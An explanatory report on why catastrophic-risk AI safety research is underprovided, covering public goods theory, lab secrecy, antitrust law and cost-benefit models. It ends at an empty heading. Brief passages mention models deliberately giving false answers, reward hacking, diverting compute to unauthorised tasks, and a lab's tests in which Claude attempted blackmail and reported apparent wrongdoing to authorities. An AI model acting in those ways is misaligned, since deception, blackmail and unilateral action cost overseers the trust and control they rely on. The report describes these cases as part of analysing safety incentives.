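# Catastrophic-risk AI safety research as an underprovided public good

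## What is catastrophic-risk safety research, and what makes something a public good?

Catastrophic-risk AI safety research is work on lowering the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. University groups, nonprofits and government institutes do the rest. The standard economic argument is that profit-seeking companies will do too little of this research because they bear the cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who pay them nothing. This argument comes from the theory of public goods and the economics of invention, which took their modern form in the 1950s and early 1960s.

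### What the research consists of

Alignment researchers try to make a model use its abilities as its developers, users or society intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to explain why it produced a given output. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Other teams build safeguards against misuse, for instance by training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

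Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that some specialists think loss of control is implausible, while others think even human extinction is a plausible outcome. The economic argument does not depend on their agreeing. If the chance is above zero and research can reduce it, somebody has to pay for the research, and the size of the chance affects how much is worth paying.

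Reliability work differs from catastrophic-risk research, even when the same engineers do both. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. They give mundane examples of failure, such as legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents, an invented discount for bereaved passengers, and buggy code. The person affected is usually a customer, who can complain or switch to another lab's model. A lab that fixes the fault may therefore earn back what it spent, but nobody has a comparable experience of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

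Catastrophic-risk safety research overlaps with work on ordinary product reliability. In adversarial training, for example, developers construct inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to handle them. This can make a product more reliable for ordinary customers and harder for a terrorist to misuse, so a lab may reduce catastrophic risk somewhat even when it is only trying to improve its product.

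### Public goods, externalities and free-riding

In economics, whether something is a public good depends on two properties, rivalry and excludability, and has little to do with whether a government supplies it. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can practicably shut others out. A grain of rice is both, because only one person can eat it and a shopkeeper can withhold it until somebody pays. Fish in the open sea are rival but hardly excludable, because fencing them off is impractical. A film in a cinema is excludable but not rival, because the cinema can turn people away and one viewer's enjoyment uses none of the film up.

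A streetlight is neither excludable nor rival. It shines even on a neighbour who refused to contribute, and her use of it doesn't dim it for anyone else. Economists call such a good a public good, and national defence is the textbook case. Whether a good is public can change with technology and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* gives the example of radio, which was a public good while broadcasters had no easy way to stop people from tuning in.

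An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who took no part in deciding it. Factory smoke is a negative externality for people downwind, and pollination by a beekeeper's bees is a positive externality for the orchard next door. Every public good has positive externalities, because people who did not pay for it still benefit. But not every positive externality comes from a public good. Pollination need not be one, because the beekeeper can move the hives away from an orchard whose owner will not pay.

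Free-riding means enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing to it. The neighbour under the streetlight is free-riding, and even a decent person might do the same once she notices that the lamp will shine on her whether or not she pays.

### How much of a public good is enough?

Someone who buys rice compares its price with what another bag is worth to her, and stops when it is no longer worth the money. That gives a sensible total, since each bag feeds one household. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and what it is worth to all of them added together. The economist Paul Samuelson put this into mathematical form in 1954, in a paper called *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, and traced the theory behind it to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. For a public good that *n* people enjoy, the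 condition is:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, meaning the most she would give up in other things to get one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. Society should keep spending until the two sides are equal. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's choices. Real taxes do, for example by discouraging work, so a dollar of revenue can cost the public more than a dollar and the rule needs adjusting.

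The condition follows from nonrivalry alone. Excludability, which the economist Richard Musgrave brought into the discussion in 1959, affects whether anyone can collect the money.

A small example shows where voluntary payment goes wrong. Ana, Ben and Chloe live on an unlit lane, and each lamp costs $300. Any given lamp is worth the same to all three, and each extra lamp is worth less to them than the one before.

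| Lamp | Worth to each neighbour | Worth to all three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $350 | $1,050 | $300 |
| Second | $200 | $600 | $300 |
| Third | $120 | $360 | $300 |
| Fourth | $60 | $180 | $300 |

Lamps come in whole numbers, so Samuelson's condition here means adding lamps as long as the third column is at least as large as the fourth. The lane should therefore have three lamps. But a neighbour who considers only her own costs and benefits will pay for one lamp at most, because the second costs $300 and is worth $200 to her.

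Suppose that they try to do better and agree to buy one lamp each. Everyone then gets $670 worth of light for $300, a gain of $370. Chloe sees that if she backs out, the other two lamps will still give her $550 worth of light for free, so she backs out. Ben is now $250 ahead, but he can get $350 worth of light for free from Ana's lamp if he backs out too, so he does. Ana keeps her lamp because it is worth $50 more to her than it cost. The lane ends up with one lamp instead of three, and all of them, including the two free-riders, are worse off than under the agreement.

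Each neighbour in this example receives a third of the benefit she pays for. When a good protects billions of people, any one payer receives a far smaller share, which this report later quantifies by comparing private and social value.

Real people free-ride less than Chloe and Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment in which ten students each receive €10 and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If all ten give everything, each leaves with €20. If one gives nothing while the other nine give everything, that student leaves with €28. Purely self-interested students would give nothing, yet total contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the level that would be best for the group. Contributions fall as the game is repeated and rise when the players can talk face to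 face.

Students playing for €10 are a poor model of a company with shareholders, but the result does correct a common overstatement. The theory's plausible prediction is too little spending, not zero spending, so it is not refuted when a lab spends something on preventing catastrophe, or confirmed just because the budget is small. A good is underprovided when its supply stops short of the point where one more dollar of spending would produce one dollar of total benefit across everyone. Finding that point requires an estimate of the benefit as well as a figure for current spending.

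### Why companies underinvest in research of any kind

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a free-enterprise economy will invest too little in research. One reason is that research is risky. Nobody can predict what a project will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. The main reason is that a company can keep only some of the value of what it discovers. Using a finding tends to reveal it, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The information that research produces is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

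Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show can withstand high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that property. They also benefit the next inventor, who is prompted to examine chemically related metals, and the people who use what that inventor finds. No workable patent law would let the original researchers charge all of these people. Underinvestment is therefore worst in basic research, because its results are mostly used in further research.

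A finding costs the same to produce whether one firm applies it or a thousand do, so once it exists, the best price for using it is just the cost of passing it on. A company that charges for its discovery or keeps it secret earns more from the research, but other people then use too little of it. Arrow concluded that the best outcome would require governments, or other bodies not guided by profit and loss, to finance research.

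*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether compulsory insurance could make AI companies safer, applies this reasoning to AI safety. Safety research has high upfront costs and large spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for it, and the study infers that exploratory safety work is probably in short supply. It leaves open how much of the needed safety work is exploratory and how much is incremental. The split matters because, on Arrow's account, a company can more easily recover the cost of incremental improvements to its own product.

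Catastrophic-risk research also has a problem that Arrow's metal does not. Even under a perfect patent system, in which the lab that invented a safety technique could charge every other lab for using it, the other labs would pay only what the technique was worth to them. The price would still leave out the stake of the people a catastrophe would kill, because most of them are not party to the sale.

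### The knowledge, its use and the lower risk

People who call AI safety a public good may mean quite different things. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, separate technical tools, scientific knowledge and governance institutions, and find that some parts of the field fit the definition of a public good much better than others. To understand who pays, it is more useful to divide the work by the stages a single result goes through between the laboratory and the world.

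Say that researchers at a lab devise a test that catches a model giving false answers on purpose. What they have first is knowledge of how the test works. That knowledge is nonrival, since any number of labs can apply it without wearing it out. Once the lab publishes it, nobody can practicably be shut out, and it is a public good. While the lab keeps it secret it resembles the film in the cinema, nonrival but excludable. (How long a lab can really keep such a secret is a separate question.)

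The lab then runs the test on its own models, which takes computing power, staff time and perhaps a postponed launch. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the computing power, money and specialised talent behind safety work are rival and excludable, and the lab decides whether to spend them. Running the test is therefore a private act, and its effect on outsiders is an externality. Outsiders have no say, but they are spared a danger if the lab finds and fixes the fault, and exposed to it if the lab skips the test and releases the model anyway.

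Finally, the lower risk that everyone then enjoys is a public good in the full sense. One person's protection from an engineered pandemic doesn't reduce anyone else's, and no lab could limit a lower chance of human extinction to its paying customers.

Safety knowledge and the safety it produces are separate goods. A grant can fund the knowledge, but a published test reduces risk only if labs run it. Secrecy can make the knowledge excludable, but the resulting safety is still a public good. Blomquist and colleagues similarly argue that a state may withhold safety tools to keep a technological lead over its rivals, particularly where the same tools make AI more capable, even though the benefit of safer AI remains nonrival and nonexcludable.

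This externality differs from the textbook case, in which only third parties are harmed, like the people downwind of the smoke. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical study of the race to build human-level AI, stresses that an AI catastrophe would hit the developers too. A lab's owners and staff therefore have their own reason to prevent it, much as Ana has a reason to buy one lamp. But they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, and the lab's incentive doesn't reflect the harm to everyone else.

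### The market failure in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the four broad challenges that make general-purpose AI hard to manage. They write that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal level of risk reduction. They observe that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Many AI harms would also fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient reason to fund research and other efforts to reduce them. In their example, an AI system lets people create sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

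The same passage identifies two complications. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful rival. It is also unclear how well existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, since harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In their chapter on societal resilience (the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them), Bengio and colleagues state that AI developers currently internalise only some of the potential cost of the risks.

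This claim is about the direction of incentives, and the passage gives no figure for it. The example is also a fairly mild illustration, because the harm has already occurred and an identifiable victim might complain or sue. A catastrophe would spread the loss over billions of people, nearly all of them strangers to the lab.

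## Can a lab keep the benefits of its safety research to itself?

A lab can keep some of the benefits to itself. It can withhold a finding for a while, and it can hold on for longer to the staff, models and computing power that make the finding useful. But it cannot limit the lower risk of catastrophe to its paying customers.

### What a lab can withhold

As long as the lab keeps secret the test that catches a model giving false answers on purpose, competitors have to wait for a leak or work out the method themselves.

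A lab may not be able to keep its safety research to itself for long. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about what labs leave unpublished, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The essay says this may help labs in the same area but probably doesn't reach labs in China. Blomquist and colleagues also expect secrecy to be temporary. They argue that intellectual property law may delay an advance in interpretability, but that the advance ultimately influences practice across a field whose researchers have long posted papers and code openly.

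Know-how is harder to copy, even when nobody hides it. A paper on the lie-catching test doesn't give a competitor the engineers who remember why the first four versions failed, or the computing power to run the test on every new model. The competitor also has to adapt the method to models it trained differently. Some know-how is never written down, because researchers consider small engineering improvements too minor to write up, although many of them together can amount to real progress. Publication therefore lowers the cost of safety for competitors but doesn't eliminate it.

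### Why a lab might hoard findings, or share them

The closed-door essay uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important findings for commercial reasons, and suggests several such reasons. Corporate customers may prefer "the only safe lab", and a lab loses that title if it gives its methods away. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, such as a cure for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without really doing it. A lab that expects stricter regulation may want to be the only one ready for it. A lab might also bury a technique that it finds too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab isn't using it.

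A commenter on the essay pointed out a weakness in the reputational motive. A customer who cares about human extinction and picks the lab that does most to prevent it should reward publication as well as research, because publishing a safety method lets other labs use it and so reduces the danger further. Secrecy helps a lab attract customers only when they want the safety for themselves, as with a model that doesn't divert the company's computing power to unauthorised tasks. On this reasoning, labs have most reason to withhold findings that also improve their products. If such a finding would reduce catastrophic risk, withholding it also deprives the public of that benefit.

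Labs may also gain by sharing their safety research. If one lab's model can't solve a customer's problem, a competitor can win the business by showing that its own model can. But serious safety failures are rare, so a competitor can't easily show that its model is less prone to them, and a frightened customer may give up on AI altogether. Each lab therefore has an interest in making the others safer, though not more capable. If this argument is right, we should still expect too little safety research, even from labs that share it, because much of the gain from a trusted industry goes to competitors.

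One objection is that customers can easily compare some safety work. They can see which of two models refuses a harmless request, and labs compete over that as they do over other features. Both arguments can hold if they apply to different findings. Labs would then guard research on behavior that customers can see and be more willing to share research on rare disasters.

The self-driving car industry offers a precedent for hoarding safety knowledge. In 2025 interviews described in the closed-door essay, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry regarded this knowledge as a private competitive edge, and that companies were reluctant to share crash data. One interviewee complained that cars from different companies drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. The parallel is imperfect because buyers already demand safety from a car and companies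 have to demonstrate it before they can deploy, so safety is much more central to the product than it is for a chatbot.

A lab can also have good reasons to withhold research. Publishing a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards would help criminals, and some safety results would help competitors build more powerful systems. Writing a careful paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next problem. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is withholding research for these reasons or to keep the benefits to itself.

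### What labs published, shared and withheld in 2025 and 2026

Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how much of its safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and that most of the work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. They may both be right, since French-Owen was describing a much wider body of work. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

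The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that researchers at Google DeepMind faced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had to convince several colleagues before publishing. The embargo was not specific to safety research, but former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or reflect badly on the safety of its Gemini models. Google DeepMind nevertheless published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of human-level AI.

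A lead researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff were "generally very free to publish things", though teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Anthropic drew hostile press coverage in 2025 after disclosing that its Claude model had attempted blackmail in tests and had sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. One commenter on the essay saw the coverage as punishment for the only lab that published such results. Another thought that Anthropic had presented the reporting of wrongdoing as a feature, and that critics were entitled to object.

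All this evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. The essay states with confidence that labs keep some safety research internal, but it is much less certain about why, and tentatively attributes most of it to lack of time and the modest novelty of the work. A count of each lab's safety papers over several years, which the essay proposes as future work, would be better evidence, although it would still miss whatever the labs never wrote up.

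Labs also share findings with one another without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The public description does not mention sharing remedies, and the full terms are not public. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the exercise was limited to models already on public release. In September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety partnerships with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

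### How separate efforts add up

How much safety the public gets depends on how the labs' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that contributions to a public good can combine: the sum, the weakest link and the best shot.

In a sum, each unit counts equally, whichever lab contributes it. Suppose three labs write 500, 300 and 100 questions for a shared test of dangerous biological knowledge. The test has 900 questions, and another 100 from any of the labs would bring it to 1,000.

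To illustrate the weakest-link case, Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident maintains the sea wall on their own land. If three stretches of the wall are 3, 3 and 1 metres high, the island is protected only against a 1-metre flood, and raising either of the taller stretches would not protect it any further.

In a best-shot public good, everyone's benefit depends only on the largest contribution. Suppose three labs each develop a method for detecting when a model lies, and the methods catch 40%, 60% and 90% of lies. If the labs share their methods, and the weaker two catch nothing that the best one misses, all three labs will use the 90% method. Improving the first method from 40% to 80% would have been wasted effort, because the labs would still use the 90% one.

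A shared alignment method fits the best-shot case because it has to be discovered only once. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) in this category, and infer that funders should concentrate resources on key technical problems and make sure the solutions reach everyone. However, each lab would prefer that another lab pay for the research.

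A single careless developer fits the weakest-link case, though not perfectly. Suppose three labs each hold a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and the yearly chance of a disastrous leak is 1% at two of them and 20% at the third. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 22%. That chance falls only to 20% if the two careful labs eliminate their own risk, but to about 3% if the careless lab matches the other two. Extra care at the careful labs still reduces the risk, unlike extra height on a tall stretch of wall, but it cannot make up for the third lab's carelessness.

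The problem remains even when every developer means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies to AI an idea from philosophy called the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to take it. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

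The same research can fall under both cases at different stages. Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, but the method protects the public only if every developer of dangerous models uses it. A philanthropist who pays for the discovery therefore hasn't ensured that developers will adopt it.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. An islander who skimps on the wall lowers her own protection too, so she gains little by free-riding. If the residents are alike, they may well build the wall to the right height voluntarily. This depends on everyone behind the wall also helping to build it. With frontier AI, billions of people depend on the safety work of a handful of labs. Even if the labs all worked to the same level of safety, that level could suit them and still leave everyone else exposed.

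### The case for a global public good, and its drawbacks

Blomquist and colleagues examine the international side of the problem in a 2025 paper whose authors come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and about ten other institutions, including two Chinese universities. They see advantages in calling AI safety a global public good. The label gives governments a reason to spend public money and to coordinate, because neither markets nor individual states will supply enough of such a good. It also leaves room for states to act alone, since a country with enough at stake may pay for safety whatever others do. But they warn that great powers acting separately could intensify the race between them.

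The first drawback the paper discusses is that responsibility may become diluted. At present, critics can demand action from a few leading labs and governments. If safety is everybody's job, those few may find it easier to do less. The paper therefore favours building on national and regional rules, as nuclear and aviation safety did, before relying on global ones.

Another difficulty is that safety research overlaps with capability research, which gives states their reason to withhold safety tools from rivals. The authors think that some safety work can be cleanly separated from capability work, such as incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content, but that much alignment research and methods for supervising highly capable models cannot. Labs can also exploit the overlap by describing capability research as safety research, a practice known as safety-washing.

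Poorer countries had little part in creating the danger, and may object that uniform safety rules will slow their access to a technology they need for development. The paper compares this with climate negotiations, where similar fears led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

Finally, the label could discourage the companies that do the research. If everyone expects a lab to give its findings away, the lab pays for the research but loses the advantage, which is the problem Arrow described. Blomquist and colleagues do not estimate the size of the shortfall. They present the paper as a research agenda and caution that not every author agrees with every point.

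### Pooled research as a club good

Labs can get around part of Arrow's problem by pooling their research. Economists call something a club good if it is nonrival but excludable, as the film in the cinema was. A joint research project can work the same way, with members splitting the cost and only members getting the results.

When labs pool the cost of safety research, they account for its benefits to one another but not to the public. If an evaluation tool costs $60 million to build and is worth $30 million to each of three labs, none of them would build it alone, but together they could pay $20 million each and come out $10 million ahead. If a second tool costs $120 million and is worth $30 million to each lab and $1 billion to the public, the labs would turn it down even as a group, because it is worth only $90 million to them combined.

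Excluding others can also backfire. If the danger comes from a careless developer outside the club, the members are safer when that developer has their tool, so they may do best to provide it for free.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, suggests that governments require labs to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Because the mutual would bear the losses, it would have reason to fund safety research, and the labs would in effect be partners in a compulsory joint venture. The paper acknowledges that such an insurer would not pay for entirely new and speculative ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products.

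### How competition law complicates cooperation

Competing companies that cooperate may break competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn certain kinds, chiefly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

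Felstead thinks most joint safety research would probably survive an antitrust challenge. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing. Partners who notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. He thinks uncertainty is what deters labs. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on how they would assess collaborations between competitors. Even the old guidelines would have done little to reassure frontier labs, because their safe harbor covered a research venture only if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

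An agreement to pause development carries far more legal risk than an agreement to do research together. It restricts output, and Felstead doubts that the research act would cover it. He suggests that Congress could add a narrow, time-limited exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. Labs would not need this exception if a law required them all to pause, because the pause would not depend on an agreement between them.

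The legal fight of September 2026 began over pauses in development more than over research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for one. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. A lab that asks whether cooperation is legal may therefore give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

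Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect that the labs want protection from competitors. The Trump administration dismissed a request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the labs' campaign a ruse. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a limited exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The difference between a broad and a limited exemption matters for research because labs can exchange warnings and test results without agreeing to slow anything down. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives labs more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

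The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court decision that rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety. That decision arguably prevents courts from excusing harm to competition because of benefits of another kind. If so, courts could count better or cheaper AI in a joint project's favor, but not the public good of making a catastrophe less likely. Guidance could reassure labs about what the agencies will do, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, as the four consumers did in September.

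## How much more is safety research worth to society than to a lab?

A safety project is worth the cut it makes in the probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss that the catastrophe would cause. A lab and society multiply the same cut by very different losses:

private value = Δp × loss to the lab's owners

social value = Δp × loss to everyone

Here Δp is the reduction in probability. Suppose that a safety project at a lab worth $1 trillion would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would wipe out the company, so the project is worth $100 million to the lab's owners. The catastrophe would also kill 340 million Americans. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, and avoiding 1/10,000 of it is worth $340 billion. That is 3,400 times what the owners gain. If the project costs $1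 billion, its benefit to the country far exceeds its cost, but the lab would lose $900 million by doing it.

A $1 billion project would break even for the lab only if it cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, but for Americans as a group it would break even at 1 in 3.4 million. If the project's effect fell between those two figures, it would be worth doing for Americans but unprofitable for the lab.

The ratio of 3,400 doesn't depend on Δp, which appears in both formulas and cancels out. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will therefore estimate a lower value for both society and the lab, but the same ratio.

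The example leaves out the owners' own lives and anything the lab might earn if the research also improves its product. It also leaves out future generations and about 96% of the people now alive. Adding the rest of the world is harder than multiplying by 24, because few studies have measured what people in poorer countries would pay for safety. Analysts usually take a figure from a rich country and scale it by income (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*).

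### Where the $10 million comes from

The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not from pricing a particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

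Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure how much people value a lower risk of death. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for it, or study their behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. An older method counted only lost production and so ignored the joys of life, as *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* points out.

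The official figure rises with prices and incomes. The U.S. Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and uses $14.2 million for 2025. The 2025 figure would raise the social value in the lab example to about $483 billion. Other methods give far lower values. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of human extinction by averaging $600 trillion, which the jurist Richard Posner calculated in 2004 at $50,000 a life, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world. Both numbers are well below the $3.4 quadrillion that the standard method gives for Americans alone, but even the lower one is nearly 500 times the value of the lab.

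Shulman and Thornley used the value of a statistical life to weigh the costs and benefits of a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at under $400 billion and judged that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. Because some people would survive such a catastrophe, each American's risk of death would fall by less, about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They then chose assumptions that count against the package: $7 million a life, a discount rate of 7% a year, all costs at the start of the decade and all benefits at the end. The benefit still came to $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive.

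The argument depends on the 0.1 points, which they defend only as a low bar. Most of the package is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the calculation can't show how much to spend on AI.

### Jones on how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

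His second starting point is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per head, about $85,000, but it protects all the years the person has left. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per head. This is the most that would be worth paying if the money removed the whole risk. Since it wouldn't, Jones needed a model of how much of the risk the money would remove.

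In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and mitigation, which could mean safety research or slower development. After some years AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person should spend on mitigation until one more dollar of it is worth the same as one more dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of income.

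For his main results Jones specified how the risk responds to spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending (x = 0), the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. The parameter α governs how fast the risk falls. Jones set α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. It assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and that the danger arrives in ten years. A year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025.

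| Scenario | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
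| A life counts for $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life counts for $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The optimal budget is smaller than the baseline when spending is ineffective, because extra money achieves little, and also when spending is very effective, because a smaller sum is enough.

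Jones then ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Summaries sometimes confuse the 8.1% average with the baseline result. For example, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, gives just over 8% as the baseline figure. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones summarized the result as spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

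The zeros come from low risks and ineffective spending. Jones shows that spending nothing is optimal when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

Here T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the fraction of a year's GDP that people would pay to remove all the removable risk. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If mitigation were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the optimum would be zero. The optimum would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

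### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 rule. Someone who follows the supposedly optimal plan spends 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years, or about $134,000. This lowers the person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, about a quarter of the plan's cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. In Jones's equation, mitigation has the effect of ten years of spending, but the person gives up only one year's consumption to pay for it. If the cost also covers all ten years, the first dollar of mitigation in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. For the ten-year scenarios, the correction amounts to dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% of GDP would be the right answer for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The August 2025 slides use the same calibration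 and report the same results.

Jones's conclusion that a purely selfish population should spend heavily still holds if the risk is 5%, the lower of the two survey medians. But his claim that a 1% risk is enough doesn't hold, because at his baseline effectiveness no spending is worthwhile unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

### What does a dollar of safety research buy?

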